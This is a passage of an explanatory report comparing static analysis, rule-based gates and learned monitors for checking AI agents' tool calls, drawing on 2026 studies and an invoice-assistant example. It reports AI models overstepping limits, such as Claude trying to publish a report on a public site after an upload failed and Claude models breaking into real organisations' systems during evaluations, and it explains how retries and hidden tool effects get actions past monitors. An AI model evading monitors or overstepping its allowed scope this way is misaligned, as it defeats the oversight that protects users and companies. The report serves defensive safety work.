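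Some evidence suggests that this works. In the airline tests, agents did better overall when gates refused their calls and gave reasons. After OpenAI's monitor refused seven actions, Codex found a safer way in four cases. In the other three, a person still had to answer a question, so c did not fall to zero.

Whether an agent can continue after a false alarm depends on which action was blocked. If a monitor blocks an agent from deleting a folder, the agent can often move the folder elsewhere. But if it blocks the invoice assistant from paying a genuine bill, the assistant has no other way to pay the supplier and must either ask the employee or leave the bill unpaid. Some strict designs stop legitimate work altogether.

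The new route can also be more dangerous than the old one. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it. An ordinary upload failure led to this attempt, but a false alarm could push an agent to do something similar.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get past a monitor. Suppose an agent is determined to do something unsafe and tries a different version each time. If the monitor misses 17% of such actions independently, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

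1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

Each retry gives an agent another chance to get a harmful action past a monitor. Auto mode limits this risk by handing over to a person after three blocks in a row. The monitor may also recognise all three attempts as the same action, which makes retrying less effective. A gate that is sound for a rule blocks every attempt to break that rule. A company can therefore let an agent retry more freely after a gate's refusal than after a monitor's, as long as the rule covers every route to the harm.

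False alarms are less likely to be reported when no person reads them. Google improved its checks because developers clicked "Not useful" and filed reports. An agent that is wrongly refused may produce a worse result, for example by leaving a supplier out of a summary, and the employee may never learn why. To find these errors, the company would need to record every refusal and what the agent did next, and have someone review a sample.

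Most alarms from pre-deployment analysis still go to a developer, who has to decide whether the flagged route through the tool graph is really possible. A coding agent could help by changing the design to remove the route, but somebody should check that it hasn't just renamed a step "human approval" without adding any approval.

Anthropic also reports that among its team and business customers, those who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. They chose the mode themselves, so they may differ from other users, and the figure doesn't measure how many wrong blocks they would tolerate before turning auto mode off.

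## Whether the analysed model matches the running agent

The route search proves a result about the invoice assistant's eight-step graph. That result applies to the program that pays the invoices only if the graph includes every route the program can take. Extra routes in the graph cause false alarms, which someone will eventually report, but a missing route causes no alarm. A clean result therefore looks the same whether the design is safe or the graph is incomplete.

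For a clean result to hold for the running agent, all of these must be true:

- The graph contains every tool the agent can use and every order in which it can use them.
- Each tool does only what it declares.
- Nothing changes after the check.
- The agent can't get around the gate.

### Leaving things out on purpose

Suppose the invoice assistant loads extra tools from a plug-in folder when it starts. The code available to the analyser contains only an instruction to load whatever is in the folder. The analyser can assume the folder might contain any tool, but then every design with a plug-in folder fails the check. Or it can assume the folder is empty and miss a payment tool that somebody puts there.

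Analysers for ordinary programs face the same choice, and most take the second option. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, observes that every realistic whole-program analysis tool its authors knew of was unsound on purpose. For example, JavaScript's "eval" command runs a piece of text as code, and many analysers treat it as doing nothing unless they can work out the text in advance. Treating it as able to do anything would be sound, but the analysis would then report too many possible behaviours to be usable.

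"In Defense of Soundiness: A Manifesto" calls an analysis "soundy" if it covers most of a language soundly but skips a few features that experts know to be difficult. It defends such tools because many users can accept some misses. But it objects that researchers mention the omissions in passing or not at all, so readers think the analysis is sound. Even a stated omission can mislead, because "sound except for eval" means little if nearly every large program uses eval. The manifesto therefore asks researchers to say what they leave out and to measure how much it matters in the programs they analyse.

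Analysers for agents should meet the same standard. For the invoice assistant, the statement might be:

- The graph includes the tools named in the source code, but not those in the plug-in folder.
- It treats the supplier look-up as read-only because the documentation describes it that way.
- It ignores files that one tool writes and another reads.

The company could then investigate each item, starting with the contents of the folder. It could also compare the graph with the assistant's logs, much as the manifesto suggests comparing an analysis with a program's observed behaviour. Any logged call that the graph doesn't allow proves that the graph is incomplete, though the graph could still be incomplete if the logs contain no such call.

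### Recovering the graph from code

Agentproof's results depend on its extractor, which Xavier and colleagues tested on 27 small examples that used stand-ins for the real agent frameworks. The extractor found every step and every transition between steps in these examples, but real projects are more complicated.

Often no line of an agent's code calls the email tool. The developer puts the tool in a list, and the agent kit calls it when the model outputs a request for it. An ordinary analyser looks for functions that call other functions, so it finds no connection between the agent and the tool. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines rules for 143 constructs of this kind in five kits. On a sample of 60 projects, its tool recovered a median of 17 components and 28 connections per project. Two earlier tools recovered medians of 4 and 2.5 components, and almost no connections.

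The hand-checked results are more informative than the number of connections found, because some of those connections may be wrong. The researchers ran AgentFlow on 5,399 projects to find places where text from a prompt could reach a powerful tool, then checked 100 of its reports by hand. Seventy-three were correct. In 25 of the other 27, the route was real but AgentFlow had misclassified the tool at the end, for instance by treating a read-only database query as dangerous.

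AgentFlow missed a risk in nine of 100 agents checked that had powerful tools but no report. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 5% to 16%. Most misses came from tools that the program attached while running and from developers' own wrappers around commands. The graph is therefore likely to be less complete for a company whose developers write a lot of custom code than for one that follows a kit's standard patterns.

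Data can also pass between tools that have no connection in the code, as in the token leak that ACaM traced. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent use tools from servers that other people write and run. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) points out that ordinary call graphs lack the links between such tools. Its scanner examined 10,121 MCP servers and produced 27,123 unconfirmed reports of flaws, 31% of which involved a chain of tools.

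*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which starts from sensitive operations and works backwards. Three tools might all run the same system command, but one takes the command from the agent, another replaces the agent's text with a fixed command, and the third accepts only commands on an approved list. A search for dangerous operations would flag all three, so AgentSecGraph traces where the input came from and looks for any checks along the way.

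It found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 projects with 37,542 source files. It could trace an input to 41% of them and found a possible safeguard for 13%. It traced an input for 84% of file writes, but for only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser actions, both of which are among the operations that give an agent the most freedom.

When AgentSecGraph traces no input to an operation, either the operation uses a fixed value or the analysis failed to find the input's path. Anyone who wants to miss nothing has to treat all of these cases as unknown. AgentSecGraph also recovered no information about privileges. The same delete command can be harmless under one account and disastrous under another, and which account runs it often depends on how a company deploys the program.

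Cui acknowledges these limits. The tool labels its connections "may", and the paper lists what the analysis can miss, including tools that a program registers while it runs. It also states that producing a graph for all 23,866 operations doesn't show that the graphs are correct. To fully meet the manifesto's standard, the paper would also need to measure how much the analysis misses in these 67 projects because of the features it omits.

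### What the tools really do

Even a complete graph is misleading if the "look up supplier" tool also uploads each query to an advertising company. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code. The model found a mismatch in 1,907 of them (11%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Most often, the description overstated what the tool did, which is seldom dangerous. About a quarter of the mismatches were undescribed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere.

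The true number of mismatches is probably higher. When the researchers checked 400 verdicts by hand, 8 of 200 reported mismatches were false alarms, and 5 of 200 tools that had passed were mismatched. At that miss rate, the roughly 15,000 tools that passed would include nearly 400 undetected mismatches.

Analysing the tools' code directly avoids relying on their descriptions. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that checks tool code and settings files for flaws such as exposed passwords or a tool server with access to the whole disk. On the paper's own benchmark of 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep, a general-purpose analyser, found 10. Much of the difference came from exposed passwords and flaws in settings files, which make up more than half of the benchmark and which Semgrep almost entirely missed. However, Agent Audit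 follows data only within a single Python function. If a tool passes the model's text to a helper function that runs it as a command, the scanner cannot trace the text to the command.

Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, combine static analysis with small sandboxes inside the tools. Their approach works like this:

1. The tool's developer wraps each risky operation, such as writing a file, in a sandbox that takes its limits from the agent's side with each call.
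2. Static analysis of the code produces a summary of everything the tool can do. It lists operations with and without a sandbox separately, and rejects any tool whose code might alter the limits.
3. When the agent connects to the tool server, it receives this summary.
4. Before each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the summary with the current policy. If the policy forbids something the tool can do without a sandbox, the engine refuses the call. Otherwise it sends the call with its limits.
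5. The sandbox checks the actual file path or web address, and stops the operation if it is outside the limits.

The static analysis guarantees that every risky operation has a sandbox, and the sandbox handles the values that the analysis can't know in advance. This removes many false alarms. In one test, a developer wants the agent to save a file in the project folder and then edit a settings file elsewhere, and static analysis alone has to reject both.

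The researchers tested three scenarios, each in a version that did what the user wanted and a version that went wrong:

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three scenarios show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would. The researchers also supplied the right policy for each request, including whether a file contained a secret key, but a real system would have to work these out itself. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make analysis easier. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms.

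### Why a shell defeats fine-grained analysis

A payment tool only makes payments, but a shell command can read or delete any file the agent's account can reach, or contact any address. If the invoice assistant had a shell, the analysis would have to assume that the shell step could do anything the machine allows. If the bank's login details were also on the machine, the shell could make payments, so the search would report a way around approval from every step that leads to the shell. The alarm would be correct, but the developer would get it for any design with a shell and those login details, however carefully they arranged the other steps.

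Reading each command before it runs doesn't solve this, because the agent can put the real work in a script that the command runs. Adam and colleagues say their analysis can't track what a tool does through shell commands, databases or web services.

The company could forbid the shell and give the assistant a few narrow tools instead. This suits an agent that pays invoices, but a coding agent would lose most of its usefulness.

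A sandbox could also confine the shell. If it limits every command to one folder and one web address, the analysis can use those limits as the worst case without interpreting the command itself. In the Brown prototype, a command's changes to files stay temporary until the command finishes and the system has checked them against the policy. Network requests go through a filter that allows only listed domains. In the test with the secret key, static analysis alone had to block all shell commands once the key was present, whereas the sandbox could hide the key file and let the agent publish the rest of the project. Filtering by domain is crude, though, because reading a social-media post and publishing one can involve the same domain.

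If the company does neither, it has to accept a less precise analysis. The analysis can still usefully report that the agent has an unconfined shell, but a person or another system has to judge the individual commands. Auto mode leaves most of them to its classifier.

### Changes after the check

The owner of an MCP server can change its tools at any time. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), an agent application gets the new tool names and descriptions when it restarts its connection to the server. An agent that passed the check on Monday can therefore have different tools on Tuesday, even though nobody at the company changed any code.

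For tools on its own machines, the company can rerun the analysis after every change and refuse to start a version that hasn't passed. Agent Audit can also compare current settings with a saved copy. Tools on someone else's server are harder to check, because the owner can change the code without changing the description. For these, Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which security hardware on the server produces evidence of which program is running, but their prototype doesn't include this yet.

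### A test environment with an open connection

False assumptions about an agent's surroundings have already caused harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew this.

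At first, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September 2026, after finding a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had played down evidence that the systems were real. But it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic hasn't published the settings, so we can only infer what a check could have found. Before the first run, a configuration check could probably have established whether the test machines had a network route to the internet and whether a firewall blocked outgoing connections by default. This check would search machines and connections in the same way that the check for unapproved payments searches steps and arrows. A simple look-up could also have shown that one fictional target had the same name as a real website.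 Neither check requires predicting what a model will do. Anthropic writes that carefully validating all internet access paths would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

A check of the settings file can still miss problems because the running machine may not match the file. Trying to open a connection from inside the environment tests the machine itself. In a separate incident at OpenAI, models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Even the most thorough check of the settings wouldn't have prevented this, because the sandbox failed to enforce the isolation its settings specified.

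Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. Its partners must now verify the configuration before every test. They should also have the model under test analyse the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. The model's analysis is static but not deterministic. A model inclined to escape might also leave out a weakness it found, so it would be sensible for ordinary code to check the network routes as well. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites.

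### What a monitor can't see

Learned monitors have a similar weakness, because they evaluate an action from a partial record. If the supplier look-up secretly uploads each query, a monitor that receives only the tool's name and arguments has no evidence of the upload. Static analysis of the tool's code has a clear advantage here.

A monitor can also adopt the agent's mistaken view of its environment. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them but not the third. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. This supports auto mode's practice of removing the agent's prose from what the classifier sees. Anthropic's new live monitors caught these behaviours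 reliably, but Anthropic built them in response to the incidents, so new cases would be a harder test.

Some runs never reach a monitor. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the runs. In July, it searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents but missed a set from runs that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

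A measured error rate also may not apply to new tasks. For example, auto mode's miss rate was far higher on the vague tasks from Ji and colleagues than in Anthropic's own sample. Tests of the agents themselves have the same problem. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

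A monitor has one advantage over a graph when the agent changes. If somebody connects a payroll tool to the invoice assistant, the graph is immediately out of date, but the monitor can still evaluate the new tool's calls. However, nobody will have measured the monitor's error rate on payroll.

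## Rules and models tested on the same tasks

Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of one set of overeager actions, and four gates raised an airline agent's success rate by about 12 points. A company can't use these figures to choose between a monitor and a gate, because they come from different agents, tasks and definitions of harm. Several studies from 2026 allow a more direct comparison because they test rules and models on the same tasks. Most are small, and the researchers were usually testing their own system.

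### The same evidence for rules and a judge

*ToolGuardian* compared three ways of deciding whether a tool is malicious, giving each the same facts about the tool. The three were a set of logic rules, a program that adds up risk scores, and an LLM judge running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. Half of the 16 tools were harmless. The others kept their ordinary descriptions but did something malicious, such as sending database records to an outside server.

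They added evidence in four stages. These are the F1 scores for rejecting malicious tools:

| Evidence | Logic rules | Risk scores | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.56 | 0.56 | rejected nothing |
| Plus a record of system calls | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Plus effects observed in a test run | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

With descriptions alone, the logic rules rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones, which is no better than chance. With the observed effects, all three methods rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones.

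The source code showed more of what each tool could do, so the logic rules and the judge each caught a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. The scoring program caught all eight malicious tools but rejected five harmless ones. The rules and the judge both rejected a harmless terminal controller, which really can run programs and capture the screen.

With only 16 tools, one more miss would lower a score of 0.86 to 0.77, so the small differences in the table mean little. The scores also leave out some of the burden on users, since even at their best stage the logic rules admitted every harmless tool only with restrictions.

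In a second test, the three methods judged 20 tool calls and sequences of calls in the context of a task. In one sequence, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside service. Each step is acceptable alone, but together they could send private records outside the company. All three methods got all 20 cases right, but the researchers designed the cases and the rules together, so the result mainly shows that all three can carry out the same policy.

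The results changed when the researchers removed parts of the policy. Without explicit rules, the judge got 15 cases right (75%) and became too cautious. It blocked four legitimate cases, when the published scores imply there were only six, and let one unsafe case through. Without its rules about combinations, the scoring program got 16 right and allowed four unsafe sequences that no remaining rule forbade.

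### What a command does when it runs

A coding agent's shell commands are a harder case, because the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and builds the program again. But each project's Makefile defines what `clean` does, and it might delete the source code.

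The Caper system runs each command in a container that has no network access and that it can restore to its earlier state. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. An LLM judge then compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the judge approves; otherwise, it undoes them and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with other approval systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 shell tasks, each with a possible harm, such as leaking a password. The second benchmark, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a script or program secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless script or program.

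| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-damage tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, with an LLM for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (learned guard) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (learned guard) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (learned guard) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
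| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On SABER, the rule-based checker and auto mode had almost the same harm rate. On the hidden-damage tasks, every system that judged only text did badly, whether it used rules or a model. TS-Guard led to more harm than having no approval step. It blocked 39% of all commands but rarely the harmful one, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the program before running it.

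The auto mode result needs some caution because the researchers replaced Anthropic's classifier model with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and ran auto mode inside Claude Code, while most of the other systems used a different agent program. Caper kept its advantage when it ran inside Claude Code with the same judge model, with harm at 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on the hidden-damage tasks.

The best evidence about the value of facts comes from changing what Caper's judge received on the hidden-damage tasks:

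| The judge received | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the judge could reduce harm only by blocking most safe commands too. With them, a weaker judge model also blocked far fewer safe twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but a third of its dangerous tasks still ended in harm, so the observed effects did not make up for the weaker model.

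Each system ran each task only once, and Caper's developers built the benchmark on which it did best. A malicious program could also detect the container and delay its harmful actions, which the developers didn't test. Caper suits actions that a computer can undo, but the invoice assistant can't make a trial payment at a real bank and then reverse it.

### Turning a written policy into working rules

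Every method in ToolGuardian needed explicit rules, but many companies have their policies only as ordinary documents. *NOMOS* presents a compiler that turns such a document into a policy gate in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules. It must choose from a fixed list of conditions, such as "the user has not confirmed", and it does the whole job five times.
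3. Ordinary code compares each candidate with the definitions of the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects any that can't work. A majority vote then drops candidates that appeared in too few of the five attempts.
4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The researchers compiled the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark also used in the earlier test of four airline gates. Many of the model's candidates needed the third pass because they were structurally defective, meaning that they named real tools but could not work as written. These made up 29 of the 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13%).

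For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the agent has authenticated the customer. This rule also blocks the two tools that look up the customer's identity, so the agent could never authenticate anyone and every conversation would fail. A human reader would assume that these two tools are exempt, but code applies the rule literally. The compiler repaired the rule by adding the exemption.

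Other candidates required the customer's confirmation to check a flight, or tested an argument that the tool didn't have. The airline candidates had more defects, partly because 11 of them applied to all tools and the compiler couldn't narrow them down. A stronger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. When the researchers switched off all the checks on another batch of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

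These structural checks can't establish whether a rule matches the meaning of its policy clause. While developing the compiler, the researchers gave it a telecom policy that requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that passed every structural check but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them.

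The researchers found the mistake by replaying old transcripts of agents running without a gate. In successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). A company with records of successful runs could test a new rule this way before switching it on, without needing a model for the replay.

### How much the gates prevented

With the compiled rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. *NOMOS* measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because a gate tested against its own rules will always score perfectly.

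The size of the airline improvement depends on how one reads the policy. If one "yes" from the customer may cover several announced changes, the rate without the gate was only 36.8%. The gated airline agent also made a third as many state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, because the gate refused many of its attempts. It still completed more tasks, 47.6% instead of 39.2%, though on single attempts this difference could be chance. In the shop, more than half of the remaining violations were of two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

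The researchers also reran Progent, the system that has a model write new permissions for each task. Progent's own paper reports that these permissions cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by about three points. The rerun covered only AgentDojo's banking tasks and used a smaller open model, Gemma 4 26B, both as the agent and to write the permissions:

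| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Both systems enforce their rules with code, so the difference comes mainly from the source of the rules. In one task, the user asks the agent to "pay the bill, like last month". The request doesn't name an account, so permissions based on the request can't restrict the payment to the right account, and a payment to an attacker gets through. NOMOS has a standing rule that the recipient must be someone the user named or who appears in the transaction history.

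This rule also has a gap because it allows payments to known payees. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to a planted instruction by making such a payment. The comparison with Progent is somewhat uneven because the researchers tested their own gate and revised their banking policy after looking at ordinary runs. With only 16 banking tasks, the difference in ordinary tasks completed could be due to chance.

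Sankar and colleagues ran another comparison on τ²-bench with five Qwen models. A call that their own policy forbids took effect in 2.0% of runs with no guard, 1.6% with the learned guard ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent and 0% with their gate, LEANGUARD. LEANGUARD's rate is zero by design because it enforces the same policy used to count violations. The differences between the other three could easily be chance, so this test doesn't establish whether a learned guard beats task-specific rules.

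An alternative that takes less work is to put the rules in a file that the agent reads. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested such a file along with a gate in front of a simulated web service. The agents tried to make a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the file and twice with it. All five attempts came from one of the three agents, and the gate blocked them all. This is too little data to tell whether the file changed the agents' behaviour. The study didn't test a learned monitor.

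### When a judge and a rule disagree

Two of these studies also had an LLM judge review the same calls that the rules checked. *NOMOS* had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 airline and retail calls against the clauses in the handwritten rules, and it disagreed with the rules on 77 of them. The researchers had deliberately included many violations, so this rate of disagreement isn't typical.

In 30 cases, the records show that the judge was wrong. For instance, it ruled four times that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for the airline's 24-hour cancellation period. Another 43 cases depended on how to read the policy, usually on whether one confirmation covers several changes. In three cases the rules were wrong, and one case remained unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so current models probably make fewer mistakes about dates.

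The judge also helped find an error shared by two sets of rules. The airline doesn't let basic-economy passengers change their flights, but it does let them upgrade their cabin. The compiled rule and the handwritten rule both blocked the upgrade. Comparing the two rules could not have revealed the error, but the judge, which had the full policy, flagged the refusals.

Sankar and colleagues found a similar mix. Their judge flagged 88 runs in which LEANGUARD had allowed every call. Some of these flags were errors, because the judge lacked facts that LEANGUARD had. For example, it flagged 18 calls that switched on roaming, although the system's records showed that the customer's line was abroad. In other runs, the agent broke parts of the written policy that nobody had turned into rules, such as when it may transfer a customer to a person.

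A company could therefore use a judge to look for missing or mistaken rules, then have a person check its findings before changing the gate. The judge could make some mistakes and still be useful for this.

### Legitimate work that gates block

The rules that stopped attacks in *NOMOS* had very different costs in the four parts of AgentDojo:

| | Attacks that succeeded: without / with gate | Tasks completed, no attack: without / with gate |
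|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% / 0.0% | 79.2% / 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% / 3.6% | 75.0% / 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% / 0.0% | 87.5% / 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% / 0.0% | 90.5% / 14.3% |

The main rule allows the agent to act only on recipients, links and files that the user named, and in banking also on earlier payees. In Slack, users ask for things like a summary of the article Bob posted. The agent finds that link by reading a message, and it would find an attacker's link the same way, so the rule blocks both. The rule wouldn't hurt an invoice assistant that pays only suppliers in the register, but it would make an assistant for team messages almost useless.

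AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers, who already knew the attacks, wrote a one-page policy for each part. A company's existing policies might stop fewer attacks.

LEANGUARD blocked even more legitimate work on DTap, a larger set of simulated workplaces. It cut the success rate of direct attacks, in which the user's own request is malicious, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks planted in content the agent reads from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%, because Sankar and colleagues let them read data but not change anything. In the telecom workplace, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, the agents completed as many tasks as before, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

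LEANGUARD also blocks a call if it can't determine what the call would do. It blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, nearly half of them shell commands. Another 835 were orders to trade shares at the market price, which have no fixed price to check.

Legitimate tasks failed mainly because of the permissions the researchers chose, rather than because of these unclear calls. Sankar and colleagues looked at 1,918 tasks that agents completed without the gate but failed with it. An unclear effect triggered the first block in only 67 of them. In 810, the agent first lacked permission to change something, and in 992 the gate had refused to register a patient in the medical workplace. Other permissions might have produced a very different result.

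The reason a gate gives for a refusal also affects how much work agents complete. On τ²-bench, telling the agent which rule it had broken, with a hint about what to do, reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents went on to complete 48 actions that were initially refused, up from 34.

### Time and running costs

*NOMOS* includes the most direct test of a gate against a model that reads the written policy. The researchers built an LLM verifier that reviews the conversation before every state-changing call, following the design of PolicyGuard, an earlier system. Airline agents completed 47.2% of tasks with the verifier and 47.6% with the gate. They completed 38% of tasks in all five attempts with the verifier and 32% with the gate, a difference that could be due to chance.

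The two checks differed much more in speed. An average conversation took 37.1 seconds with the verifier, 21.3 seconds with the gate, and 20.1 seconds with neither. The verifier made 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the gate made none and took about three millionths of a second per decision. The verifier also depended on the quality of its model. When it used a model that ran on the researchers' own machines, agents completed only 16% of tasks in all five attempts. Task completion rates don't show how many violations the verifier let through.

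In the tests by Wu and colleagues, CARE's rules took almost no time, and the three learned guards took between 0.3 and 3.9 seconds per decision. Caper's judge took 3.2 seconds, plus about half a second to run an approved command in the container, which adds roughly 40 seconds to a task with about ten commands. Caper also raised the total cost of a task, including the agent itself, from 0.6 cents to 1.9 cents. The extra 1.3 cents is very little compared with the two dollars of employee time that a wrong block cost in the earlier example, so a company is more likely to be bothered by the delay than by the added cost.

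Most of the work for a gate comes before it runs. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with a commercial model, but a person had to write the list of conditions and the code that tests each one. *ToolGuardian* likewise found that its logic solver took negligible time and that most of the effort went into writing the rules and their exceptions. Neither study measured how many hours the writing took.

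### How much depends on the kind of check

When a rule-based check and a capable model were given the same facts and a full policy, they performed about equally well, but the evidence for this is thin. A method that gets 20 cases out of 20 right could still have a true error rate of about 14%, and the airline test could have missed a difference of several points between the gate and the verifier.

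Changes to the facts or the policy had much larger effects. Caper's judge went from blocking 62% of safe commands to blocking 1% with the same model. A company unhappy with its check should therefore first find out what information the check lacks and which rules nobody has written down. Otherwise, replacing a gate with a monitor, or the reverse, may just reproduce the same errors.

The choice between code and a model judge still matters for some decisions. Code is faster, cheaper and more reliable at comparing dates and amounts, while a judge can detect when a rule forbids something the policy allows. Model quality also matters, as the weaker versions of Caper's judge and the airline verifier showed.

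None of these studies measured how often a gate and a monitor miss the same unsafe actions, which a company would need to know to predict the benefit of using both. They also did not compare a search of an agent's tool graph with a monitor on the same agent, or apply fixed rules to Caper's record of observed effects. A rule such as "block any command that deletes source files" might have caught much of the hidden damage without a judge.

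They also used tasks in which danger was common, sometimes in half the cases or more, so they don't show what share of blocks would be mistaken in real work. The invoice company could learn more by running a gate and a monitor silently on a month of its own tool calls, then having someone review every call that either would have blocked and a random sample of the rest.

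## What each kind of check can promise

If a customer asks the invoice company whether its assistant is safe, the company can use static analysis or a gate to support a claim about every run, under listed assumptions. It can also use a learned monitor to support a claim about a rate, for actions like those in the monitor's test. People often shorten these claims to "provably secure" and "no attack succeeded", leaving out the conditions that make them true.

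### The two statements in full

The static statement might read:

> In every run of the invoice assistant as modelled in its tool graph of 1 December, no payment above 1,000 dollars happens without a person's approval. This assumes that:
>
> - the graph includes every tool the assistant can use and every order in which it can use them
> - the payment tool is the assistant's only way to pay anyone
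> - the tool pays exactly the amount that the code checked
> - the approval step asks a person, and a refusal stops the payment
> - nobody has changed the tools, the graph or the amount check since 1 December

The graph search that separates small amounts from large ones proves the first sentence if the assumptions hold. Somebody has to check each assumption another way, because the search doesn't prove any of them.

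For the monitor, suppose the company collects 52 unsafe actions that its assistant attempted, and the monitor misses nine of them. (Anthropic's reported 17% for auto mode implies the same numbers.) The statement would be:

> On unsafe actions like the 52 collected from June to November, the monitor misses fewer than 30%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that:
>
> - the 52 are a fair sample of the unsafe actions the assistant attempts
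> - they are separate cases, not variations on a few
> - the people who labelled them as unsafe were right
> - the monitor and the assistant are still the versions in the test
> - nobody is choosing actions in order to get past the monitor

The static statement covers one harm and allows no exceptions. The statistical one can cover every harm in the sample, including the disputed Hartley bill, but some unsafe actions will get through. If the assistant attempts 20 unsafe calls a month, as in the first section's example, a 30% miss rate would let six through.

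The company can tighten the monitor's bound by adding test cases. A thousand more clean runs would not strengthen the proof about the graph, though they might expose a wrong assumption.

### What nine misses in 52 can support

Nine misses in 52 actions is a miss rate of 17.3%, but a different 52 actions would probably have given a different rate. We can find which true miss rates fit the result by asking how surprising nine misses would be at each rate.

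If the monitor missed 30% of unsafe actions, a sample of this size would contain 15 or 16 misses on average, and nine or fewer only about 3% of the time. If it missed 9%, the sample would contain four or five on average, and nine or more about 4% of the time. Nine misses would be even more surprising if the true rate were above 30% or below 9%, so the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%.

The "95%" means that if many companies calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular monitor's true rate is in the range.

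With ten times as many cases, 90 misses in 520, the miss rate would still be 17.3%, but the interval would be about a third as wide, running from about 14% to 21%.

Only new overeager actions would narrow the interval much, because repeated runs on the same 52 mainly show how much the classifier's verdicts vary. Anthropic may have averaged several such runs for auto mode's first verdict on these actions. It also reports a 6.6% miss rate for that verdict, which doesn't match any whole number out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%).

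### No success in 720 attempts

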